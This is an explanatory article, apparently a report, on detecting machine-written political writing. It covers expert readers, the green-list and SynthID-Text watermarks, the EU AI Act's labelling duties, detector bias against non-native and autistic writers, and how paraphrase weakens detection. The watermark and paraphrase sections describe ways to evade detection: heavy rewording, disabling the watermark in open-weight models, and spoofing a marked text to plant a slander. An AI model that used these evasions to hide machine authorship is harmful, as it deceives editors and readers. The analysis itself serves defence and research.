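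An editor who wants to rely on human judgment should first test it. Staff could read a few dozen op-eds from before ChatGPT, mixed with essays on the same subjects by current models, and the editor could then rely only on those who score well. The editor would have to repeat the test as models change. Several of these readers should judge a doubtful essay separately before they discuss it. The experts managed 8 to 12 articles an hour, so a panel of five would spend a combined half an hour or so on each one. Staff could do this for a handful of essays but not for a whole inbox. Long sessions also lead to errors, as in the study by Loth and colleagues, where accuracy fell after about 30 items and people increasingly answered "fake".

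Like chatbots, human readers can give reasons for their judgements, which the editor can raise with the contributor. For example, if a reader says a quotation sounds invented, the contributor can say who said it and when.

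## How does watermarking work, and which political texts would carry a mark?

A watermark is a slight preference for certain words that the provider deliberately adds to a model's output. The preference depends on a secret key and is too faint for readers to notice. Software with the key can detect it without any information about how machine prose usually sounds, whereas other detectors and expert readers look for patterns that the model acquired in training.

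### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme on which much later work builds. A language model normally gives every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random. The watermark adds three steps before the draw:

1. The software combines the token it has just written with the key to produce a number. Some versions use several preceding tokens.
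2. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more, and split it into a green list and a red list. The share of green tokens is γ (gamma), often one half.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. (This δ has nothing to do with Burrows' Delta.)

The key and the preceding token determine the lists, so the lists change when the preceding token changes. "Taxes" might be green after "raise" and red after "higher", so the text as a whole doesn't favour particular words that a reader could spot.

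Adding δ to a green token's score multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. This affects word choice much more when several words fit than when only one does. If "tax" and "levy" are equally likely and only "levy" is green, the probability of "levy" rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a probability of 99%, that probability only falls to 93% even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green.

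Kirchenbauer and colleagues also considered a stricter rule that forbids red tokens altogether. It makes the mark detectable in as few as 16 tokens, but it would sometimes stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

### Counting green words

The detector doesn't need the model, only the text and the key. It goes through the text, recreates the two lists at each position from the preceding token, and counts how many tokens are green. A person who has never seen the lists will pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test statistic is:

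z = (g − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the number of tokens in the text. The numerator is g minus the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of g when green tokens occur only by chance.

When 65% of a text's tokens are green and γ is 0.5, the strength of the evidence for a watermark depends on the text's length. A short essay of 200 tokens would have 130 green ones. The expected number in unmarked text is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score this high. A comment of 40 tokens would have 26 green ones. The expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so z is only about 1.9, and about one unmarked comment in 25 would score at least as high.

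Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which should produce about three false positives per 100,000 human texts. That threshold would catch the essay but miss the comment. If 65% of a text's tokens are green, the text needs about 178 tokens, or roughly 130 English words, to reach the threshold. A platform could lower the threshold to catch the comment, but it would then wrongly flag about 4% of its human commenters.

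The share of green tokens depends on the size of δ and on how much somebody has edited the text. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model continue news passages with δ set to 2, about 80% of the tokens were green. The detector caught 98.4% of these 200-token texts. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few choices, typically because it was reproducing memorised text. A political text made up largely of quotations from a statute or constitution would have the same problem.

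The formula's false-positive rate is also slightly uncertain, because the formula assumes that tokens are independent. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human speechwriter who uses the full name 30 times gets 30 green tokens from one coincidence. Detectors can correct for this by counting each repeated pair only once. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the z-score is imprecise in any case and gives more false positives than its nominal rate. A provider should therefore test its detector on a large amount of human writing before relying on the calculated rate.

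Even so, this is a better basis for an accusation than a judgement of style, because a human writer has no particular reason to pick words from a secret list.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green list slightly distorts the model's word choices because it boosts unlikely words more than likely ones. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this distortion on average. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces the approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These watermarks leave the model's word probabilities unchanged and use the key in place of the random numbers that would otherwise pick among acceptable words.

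SynthID-Text does this with a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next word from its own probabilities, so a likely word may be drawn more than once. The candidates compete in pairs. For each round, the key and the preceding words assign every word a colour, green or red. A green word beats a red one, and a coin toss settles a tie. The winners go on to another round with new colours, until one word is left.

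Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, give a formula that has the same effect as one round without drawing any candidates:

new probability = old probability × (1 + c − q)

The value of c is 1 for a green word and 0 for a red one, and q is the total probability of the green words.

In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. For each combination of colours, the table shows the probability of "overcast" after one tournament round and, separately, after a green-list nudge with δ = 2.

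| "Overcast" | "Grey" | Tournament round | Green-list nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | 84% | 92% |
| Red | Green | 36% | 17% |
| Green | Green | 60% | 60% |
| Red | Red | 60% | 60% |
| Average | | 60% | 57% |

In the top row, "overcast" loses only if both candidates are "grey", which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Over many sentences, the tournament produces "overcast" exactly as often as the unmarked model would, whereas the nudge produces it less often. The tournament still leaves a trace because the winner is green more often than it would be by chance. Further rounds strengthen the trace, but each uses up some of the remaining uncertainty about the next word, so later rounds add less.

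To test whether watermarking affects quality, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to part of the live traffic of its Gemini chatbot and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. By Anthropic's account, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for unmarked answers, and raters who compared the two kinds side by side saw no difference in quality. The test did not measure how many watermarked op-eds a detector would catch.

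Tournament watermarking, like the green-list method, needs places where the model can choose among several plausible next words. Anthropic's example of a place with no such choice is the word after "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", where only "Mathematica" is correct. A column that argues a case in original wording leaves more of these choices than a list of election results, so it can carry a stronger watermark.

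### What a detected mark shows

With a strict threshold, a detected mark is near-certain evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words. The degree of certainty depends on the threshold and on how rare marked texts are. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which a platform screens a million documents, of which 1,000 carry a mark. If the detector catches 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged only three in 100,000 of the rest, there would be about 30 wrong flags, and about 97% of all flags would be correct. But the stricter threshold would miss more of the short marked texts.

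Every provider has its own key, so an investigator has to check a text for each provider's mark separately, and each check adds another chance of a false match. If the false-match rate is three in 100,000 per check, ten checks raise the risk to about three in 10,000. That is still small for one op-ed, but a platform that screens millions of posts would get about 300 false matches per million unmarked posts.

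Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude also carries the mark, because Claude chose every word. For example, a Hungarian opposition politician could write a column without AI, have Claude translate it for an English newspaper, and submit a marked text in which every argument is the politician's own.

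Light proofreading should leave little or no trace of a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up a human draft could add an AI watermark to it. Anthropic replied two days later, in effect, that this depends on how much Claude changes. If Claude corrects only the punctuation, the mark can exist only in those corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected. The warning is still reasonable, because chatbots often change far more than users expect when they ask for a light edit.

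The mark also contains no information about the user, so finding it in 20 letters to a newspaper would not show whether one person was behind them all.

A missing mark is almost no evidence of human authorship. The text may come from an unmarked model or from a provider whose detector nobody has tried. It may also be too short for the detector to find a mark, or somebody may have rewritten it. Suppose that in the inbox of 80 human and 20 machine essays, five of the machine essays carry a detectable mark. After the editor removes those five, 15 of the remaining 95 are machine-written, so finding no mark lowers the chance that an essay came from a model only from 20% to about 16%.

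### Forged marks

Providers want a mark that survives light editing, but such a mark also survives malicious editing. Someone can change a few words in a marked text to add a slander, and the detector will still attribute it to the model. Feng and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing. Researchers have also studied ways to forge a provider's mark without access to its key.

In politics, the likely victim is a writer falsely accused of using a chatbot. A rival could circulate a watermarked version of a candidate's statement as the original and cite the mark as proof that a chatbot wrote it. The rival wouldn't need to forge the mark, because a chatbot that watermarks its output would add it when rephrasing the real statement. The detector would correctly flag the circulated text, but the public would wrongly conclude that the candidate's own statement was machine-written. The candidate's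 best defence is the copy the office sent out, along with its earlier drafts.

Feng and colleagues propose adding a second mark that breaks when anyone changes the wording. Their detector can then classify a text as intact, tampered with or unmarked. This would help a provider show that somebody had altered its model's output, but it would not help the candidate, because the chatbot's paraphrase would carry both marks intact.

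Keeping the key secret makes forgery harder, but outsiders then have to trust the provider's detector. Phan and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck. A columnist accused because of a watermark could not recalculate the result.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Until 2026, companies mostly decided for themselves whether to mark text. From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes two duties that affect political writing.

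Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output, including text, in a form that software can detect. Their marking methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as is technically feasible. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

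The other duty falls on organisations that use AI to produce text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must tell readers that AI generated or altered the text. The European Commission describes an exception for text that a human has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's guidelines define the public interest broadly enough to include politics. They also require the review to be substantive, and the exception no longer applies if AI significantly changes the text after an editor has approved it.

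A newspaper that properly edits an AI-drafted op-ed therefore probably doesn't have to label it. The Financial Times' note on Ricardo Hausmann's column seems to go further than Article 50 requires. The provider must still mark the text its model generates, so an op-ed might carry a hidden mark but no visible label. The labelling duty matters more for a website that publishes political articles straight from a model. An operator who wants to deceive readers will ignore the duty, but regulators then have grounds to penalize the operator without proving that anything in the articles is false.

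The law leaves the technical details open. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still obey the law and show regulators that its own methods are adequate.

For images, audio and video, signatories generally have to use both signed metadata (information attached to the file) and a watermark. Plain text loses metadata when it is copied and pasted, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. It exempts "very short text" but requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, although according to the Code this may be less reliable than in very long text. By the earlier arithmetic, a text with 65% green tokens passes the usual threshold at about that length. Most op-eds are well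 over 200 tokens, and most comments are far shorter.

Signatories also have to offer a free detector, but for plain text they may restrict it to verified experts, including journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, because a weak result could mislead the public. An opinion editor should therefore be able to get access, but a reader who suspects a column might not. Any user can ask for a digitally signed record of a result, which would show later what the detector returned for that exact text. Providers may also report what proportion of a text their model generated, which would be useful for texts written partly by a person.

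The Code makes detection without marks optional. Its drafters judged that such "forensic" methods were not yet mature enough to meet the law's standards. That judgment seems harsh for long, unedited English text but fair for edited text and text from unfamiliar models, which matter because the law requires robustness.

By 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. These include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Several Greek and Lithuanian news outlets, such as Dimokratia and Delfi, signed the section on labelling.

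### Who marks text now?

In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year. Its staff disagreed about releasing them, partly because some users said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked. A company that watermarks text when its competitors don't risks losing those users to them, and a legal duty on every provider reduces that risk.

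OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) shows that at the end of July 2026 the company was marking images, extending this to audio, and still working on text. In October it announced a text watermark called textGrain. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the watermark covers eligible users in the European Union. Businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models can choose to switch it on anywhere in the world. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that editing can weaken the mark, according to OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to the detector first.

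Anthropic marks text with a version of SynthID-Text, and does so worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists every model from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as supporting the watermark by early December 2026. The mark may be unreliable on six older models if a user changes the settings that control how the model samples words. News organisations and fact-checkers can apply to use the detector, which is not open to the public.

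Google has marked Gemini's text for longer than either company. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that SynthID marks most of the text that Google's AI generates, and InfoQ (2026) notes that Google has open-sourced the text version. Google's public checking service is less useful to an opinion editor because it covers media other than text (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*).

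Meta and Mistral have signed the Code, which commits them to marking text, but that does not show that either has begun. Both also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The software that picks the words adds the kind of watermark described here, so anyone running the model can leave that step out. Researchers have tried building marks into a model's parameters instead, but Phan and colleagues note that further training can weaken these. An influence operation with its own computers can therefore produce unmarked text whatever the law requires of providers.

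### From an op-ed to a comment

The table applies these policies to some typical political texts as of December 2026. It assumes nobody has rewritten them, since heavy paraphrase can remove a mark.

| Text | Detectable mark? |
|---|---|
| 800-word op-ed drafted by Claude, in any country | Very likely |
| The same op-ed drafted in ChatGPT by an eligible user in France | Likely |
| The same op-ed drafted in ChatGPT by a user in the United States | No |
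| Op-ed written by a person and translated by Claude | Very likely |
| Op-ed written by a person, with punctuation corrected by Claude | Probably not |
| 30-word comment from any of these models | Almost never |
| Op-ed from an open-weight model on the writer's own computer | Only if the writer leaves the watermark on |

Several of the disputed texts in the news would have had no mark. Santiago Schnell, the Dartmouth provost, refined his column with ChatGPT, but OpenAI does not mark ChatGPT's text in New Hampshire, where Dartmouth is. A parliamentary statement drafted with ChatGPT in a minister's London office would also have no mark, because London is outside the European Union. The same statement drafted with Claude would carry one.

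Denmark is inside it, so if Mette Frederiksen's office repeated its 2023 experiment today, the ChatGPT passage could be marked, provided it was long enough. Reading the passage aloud would not remove the pattern, because the pattern is in the words themselves. An investigator could look for it in the official transcript, though every word the parliamentary reporters changed would make it a little harder to find.

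## Are non-native writers wrongly flagged as machines?

Many political texts carry no watermark, so an editor who suspects a contributor of using a machine usually has to rely on a detector or human judgement, and both go by style. If a group of people writes in a style that a detector tends to classify as machine-generated, most of the writers it wrongly flags will come from that group. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that this was happening to people who write English as a foreign language.

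### Ninety-one exam essays

In March 2023 the researchers ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and one from OpenAI, on 91 essays from a Chinese education forum. People had written these essays by 2020 for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The researchers also tested 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written.

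In the same study, nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays (89 of 91) were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors. This figure is often misquoted. Mikros, for example, gives it as the result of one detector. All seven detectors agreed in flagging only 18 essays, or about 20%. Even if seven detectors each wrongly flagged only 5% of texts, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 30% of texts would be wrongly flagged by at least one.

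To test whether vocabulary was responsible, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. After ChatGPT's edits, the average share flagged as machine-generated fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

### Why some human prose looks machine-written

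Liang and colleagues attribute the false positives to low perplexity, or predictable wording. A learner who knows only one word for "important" will use it every time, and is likely to build sentences on a few familiar patterns. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, and perplexity rose when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary.

But learners also make mistakes, to which a language model assigns low probability. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) corrected the grammar of non-native essays while changing as little else as possible. A trained detector's estimate of the probability that a machine had written them rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as for writing that was already fluent. So richer vocabulary and better grammar both make an essay more like an educated native speaker's, but they can move its score in opposite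 directions.

Detectors also wrongly flag polished prose by native speakers. At its default threshold, Smirnov's detector flagged 33.5% of New York Times articles and 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students. At equal length, most recent chatbot output was more predictable than the median text by a professional writer. A columnist whose revisions make the prose smoother and more predictable may therefore look more like a machine to such a detector. Smirnov studied research detectors and freely available ones, though, and in the independent tests described earlier, Pangram very rarely flagged human news writing.

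The conditions in which people write can matter too. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, points out that rigid instructions, house rules and templates all narrow a writer's choice of words. In the main experiment, models wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks, and only the wording of the instructions varied. This shifted the scores of all four detection methods, three in one direction and one in the other. Ministerial statements and press releases follow strict conventions, so they could be affected. But the experiment compared only machine texts, so it doesn't show how many civil servants detectors would wrongly flag.

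### Objections and the makers' replies

The 2023 study was small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledged, and most of the detectors they tested were built on GPT-2, which was already old. The two groups of writers differed in age, schooling and task as well as language. The vocabulary experiments partly control for these differences because ChatGPT reworded the same essays, although it may have changed more than their vocabulary.

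TOEFL essays are also short. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, report that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, replied that it had found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends.

Other makers have published reassuring figures. Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.032% on non-native English, compared with 0.01% in general. On the longer texts that Turnitin had used in its own evaluation, Pangram gives these rates:

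| | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Turnitin | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Copyleaks' *AI Detector Accuracy for Non-Native English Content* puts the company's false positive rate below 1%. According to the commercial website GradPilot, Pangram retested its detector on the 91 original TOEFL essays and flagged none. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector that wrongly flags 3% of such essays would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 91. The essays have also been public since 2023, so any company could have trained on them.

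Most independent tests of the leading detectors have not reported separate results for native and non-native writers. The Decoder reports that in Epoch AI's 2026 test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. But the passages came from blogs, fiction and scientific writing by 99 people, and the published results give no breakdown by first language.

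In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) tested 16 detection systems on student essays by English learners and native speakers. Pindrop, the company behind the study, says that most of the systems flagged the learners' essays more often, but that the effect was usually small. The review *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* reports a much larger gap. Across six experiments, detectors flagged a median of 55.7% of non-native students' writing and 3.2% of native speakers'. Both findings could hold if the experiments used different detectors, because error rates vary enormously between detectors.

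### Before and after a human editor

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared two versions of the same documents rather than different groups of writers. The 135,389 documents, all by non-native writers, came from Wordvice, a company that sells English editing. Each had an original version and one revised by a native-speaking editor. Wordvice forbids its editors to use AI for rewriting but lets them use it to catch mechanical errors. A typical document had 950 words, and the editor's additions and deletions together came to about 17.5% of its length.

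The researchers ran 13 free detectors on both versions. They treated documents from 2018 to 2022 as human-written, so any flag on those documents was a false positive. The table shows eight of the detectors.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI, 2019) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
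| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The extreme figures are unreliable because of how the researchers set the thresholds. They converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 with a formula they chose themselves, and flagged anything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, another method that flagged nearly everything, this meant flagging any text with a log-perplexity below 5. Judging by the published scores, the average manuscript had a log-perplexity of about 3, so the method would flag almost any fluent text, whoever wrote it. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces a similar result from a general benchmark, in which GLTR, a detector that Park and colleagues also used, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 but 0.05% at 0.95.

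The 0.0% for Binoculars is doubtful for a different reason. Binoculars should flag scores below 0.901, but the conversion formula printed in the paper flags only scores above 1. If the researchers used that formula, the average manuscript scored about 0.91, so many could have fallen below the real threshold. The formula may be misprinted, or the researchers may have inverted the ratio, but either way the figure is poor evidence that Binoculars is fair to non-native writers.

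The comparison between the two versions is more reliable, because the same formula applies to both. Editing made the manuscripts score as more machine-like on Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ and less machine-like on MAGE and RADAR. The effect grew with the amount of editing. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. Still, the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes. The size of the effects is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix gives different rates for the same period, including 75.8% instead of 88.3% for RADAR on the originals.

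The study has no native writers, so it can't show that detectors treat non-native writers worse. It also tested no leading commercial detector. About half the documents were academic and 38% were for admissions, so few resembled op-eds. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, although the mixed results do little to promote its services. The study does show that a human editor's work can change how a detector classifies a text. A diaspora writer who pays for help with an op-ed can't know whether that will make a false accusation more or less likely.

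Getting help from a chatbot is riskier now than it was in 2023. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) discuss a study of letters to scientific journals in which a detector classified at least 97% of the originals as human but flagged 75–85% after ChatGPT had polished them. The choice of chatbot can also matter. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* reports that GPTZero gave human abstracts an average AI score of 55.5% after Gemini had improved them and 19.8% after ChatGPT had. These flags are not strictly false, because a machine did change the wording, but a writer who only wanted correct English may face the same accusation as one who had a chatbot write the whole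 text.

### Autistic writers

Autistic students and academics have also reported false accusations, and some suspect their formal or repetitive style is to blame. Chambers and Kelley tested this by running OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. They compared posts from forums for autistic people with posts from general forums where people tell similar personal stories.

The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of other posts. Shorter posts were flagged more often, and posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, so the researchers repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% compared with 1.2%. After they adjusted for features such as sentence length and perplexity, posts from the autism forums had 50% higher odds of being flagged.

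Low perplexity does not explain this gap, because posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the others. The forums' topics differed, and the researchers could only infer who was autistic from where people posted. Some recent posts may also have been machine-written. The study is therefore weak evidence about current detectors, but it suggests that a detector can disadvantage a group for reasons its users have not thought to check. Genre and set-up also matter a great deal. A version of this detector flagged 93% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts.

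### Opinion essays by learners of English

Li and Wan tested open detectors on short opinion essays about whether to ban smoking in restaurants and whether students should have part-time jobs. People wrote 5,138 of the essays; most of these 2,569 writers were Asian learners of English. Twelve models wrote the others while imitating writers of different backgrounds. The writer's level of English affected every detector's accuracy, but not always to the learners' disadvantage. One detector, Binoculars, was correct about 95% of the time for learners and 90% for native speakers.

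That result is weak evidence about false accusations. Twelve of every thirteen texts in each group were machine-written, so the accuracy figures mostly reflect how well the detectors recognised a model imitating a learner. The sample also included only 73 native speakers.

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) used a larger collection that includes persuasive essays by American students. The best of their four open detectors had a recall of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students. Recall should be the share of one kind of text that a detector correctly identifies, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind it means, so these numbers can't safely be converted into false-positive rates. The collection also has over 37,000 articles sorted by political leaning, but not by the author's first language. None of these studies compared native and non-native authors of published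 op-eds.

### Does the bias belong to detection itself?

The evidence points to particular designs, above all those that treat predictable wording as evidence of a machine in itself. Smirnov explains what goes wrong. A sound test would compare two probabilities:

evidence for a machine = P(text, if a machine wrote it) ÷ P(text, if a person wrote it)

Raw perplexity roughly indicates how likely a machine is to write a text. It doesn't account for how likely a person is to write the same text, and careful people also write predictable sentences. Methods that correct for context, such as Binoculars, largely avoid this problem. Smirnov measured how often each method rated a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one, where 50% would mean no bias either way. The figure was 91% for log-rank, which uses raw predictability, but 45% for Binoculars.

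Smirnov also argues that much of what trained classifiers learn applies only to the models in their training data, and that what carries over to new models is mainly predictability, which also makes formal human prose look machine-generated. To catch 90% of texts from unfamiliar models, Smirnov's detector had to flag 69% of formal human essays from a collection it had not trained on. None of the attempted remedies removed the bias without weakening detection or moving the harm to other writers. None of 56 public detectors was both fair to formal writers and good at recognising new models.

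Some earlier results fit this argument, since Binoculars and an older version of Pangram rarely flagged human writing but missed most rewrites by some new models. The tradeoff is avoidable, though, because the best detectors in Desai and colleagues' tests caught nearly all machine texts and almost never flagged human ones. The best current products have probably also removed most of the bias against non-native writers, although the direct evidence for that comes from their makers.

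### Who would be accused in political debate?

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 opinion pieces, all written by people, and 100 of the writers are not native speakers. At the average error rates from 2023, a detector would wrongly flag about 61 of the pieces by non-native speakers and 47 of the other 900. Non-native speakers would be a tenth of the writers but would have written more than half of the flagged pieces. At the rates Pangram reports for Turnitin, about 13 pieces would be flagged, one or two of them by non-native speakers. The choice of detector could therefore affect whether migrants' letters about immigration law are published.

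Non-native writers are most at risk of being wrongly flagged when nobody chose the detector carefully. A reader who wants to discredit an exile's column can paste it into any free detection website and post the result. Short comments are more likely to be wrongly flagged than op-eds because even good detectors make more mistakes on short texts.

A more accurate detector would not help writers who depend on machine translation. If a refugee has a chatbot translate a column from Ukrainian, a detector would be right to flag the English text, even though the opinions are the refugee's own. Yet a rule against AI would not affect a senator whose aide fixes the English. Detectors also don't recognise machine translation consistently. Kirichenko cites an earlier Russian collection on which accuracy was 99% for text that models wrote freely but only 62% for machine translations. The refugee's best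 evidence of authorship is the Ukrainian draft, which an editor can ask to see.

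## Does detection survive paraphrase and imitation?

Most of the error rates given so far come from text that nobody had tried to disguise. But a contributor can have a chatbot's draft reworded, or ask the chatbot to write like a particular columnist. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether any detector can detect such text, and part of the disagreement is mathematical.

### A ceiling for every detector

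Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that the difference between human and machine text limits how well any detector can perform.

The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

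The second, total variation distance or TV, measures how far apart two sources of text are. For any set of texts, such as all essays containing the word "crucial", we can compare how often a machine and a person produce a text in that set. TV is the largest gap that any set gives, however complicated its definition. It is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. The theorem is:

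AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. This bound follows from a simpler one that matters more to an editor, which is that the share of machine texts a detector catches can't exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

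The theorem does not determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that it shrinks as models improve, and supported this with two experiments. In one, larger networks learned an artificial language more accurately. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text, although the researchers had to sort all words into five groups to make the estimate feasible. However, GPT-2 is a base model, and Reinhart and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned chatbots were no more human-like than smaller ones.

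A detector's measured performance also gives a lower bound on TV. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the best detectors caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged almost no human ones, so TV for those texts must be at least about 0.97. The ceiling therefore does not yet limit detection of undisguised chatbot prose in practice. Rewording and imitation could lower TV, and only experiments can show by how much.

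### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that an investigator often has more than one text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. As the collection grows, the TV between human and machine collections approaches 1, unless it is exactly 0 for a single post. The number of posts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the single-post TV quadruples it.

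Suppose 60% of machine posts and 40% of human posts have some feature, and the two kinds are otherwise identical. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.2. A detector that uses this feature is right 60% of the time on one post. If it classifies an account by the majority of its posts, it is right about 85% of the time with 25 posts and 98% with 100.

This argument assumes that all the posts come from the same kind of source and that each adds independent evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues extend it to texts that depend on one another, but detection then requires more texts. Twenty letters reworded from one draft therefore provide less evidence than twenty written separately.

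Their experiments used older models and are less convincing than the mathematics. Judging two passages together instead of one raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97, but if the scores follow bell curves, two independent passages should raise it only to about 0.81. The same passages may have appeared in many pairs, which would have made the test too easy.

Both theoretical results can be correct because they apply to different situations. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls the conclusion drawn from the ceiling pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the available texts. An editor who has one essay by a new contributor can benefit only from its length.

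### Rewording by machine and by hand

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) measured how much paraphrasing weakened the detectors of the time. The researchers trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. On passages by GPT-2, the heaviest paraphrasing cut the share caught by DetectGPT, which relied on predictable wording, from 70.3% to 4.6%. Detection of a green-list watermark fell from 100% to 57.2%. Early detectors from GPTZero and OpenAI performed poorly even before paraphrasing. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 13.9% to 1.2%, and OpenAI's from 21.6% to 14.8%. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

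Results for current commercial detectors conflict. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram missed at most 5% of disguised passages in any genre, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram and GPTZero each missed over 96% of machine-rewritten academic texts after a commercial service had disguised them. The two tests used different genres and disguising services, and a detector that recognises one service's output may not recognise another's. Expert human readers may be harder to fool with simple paraphrasing, since the panel of five in Russell and colleagues' experiment caught every paraphrased article.

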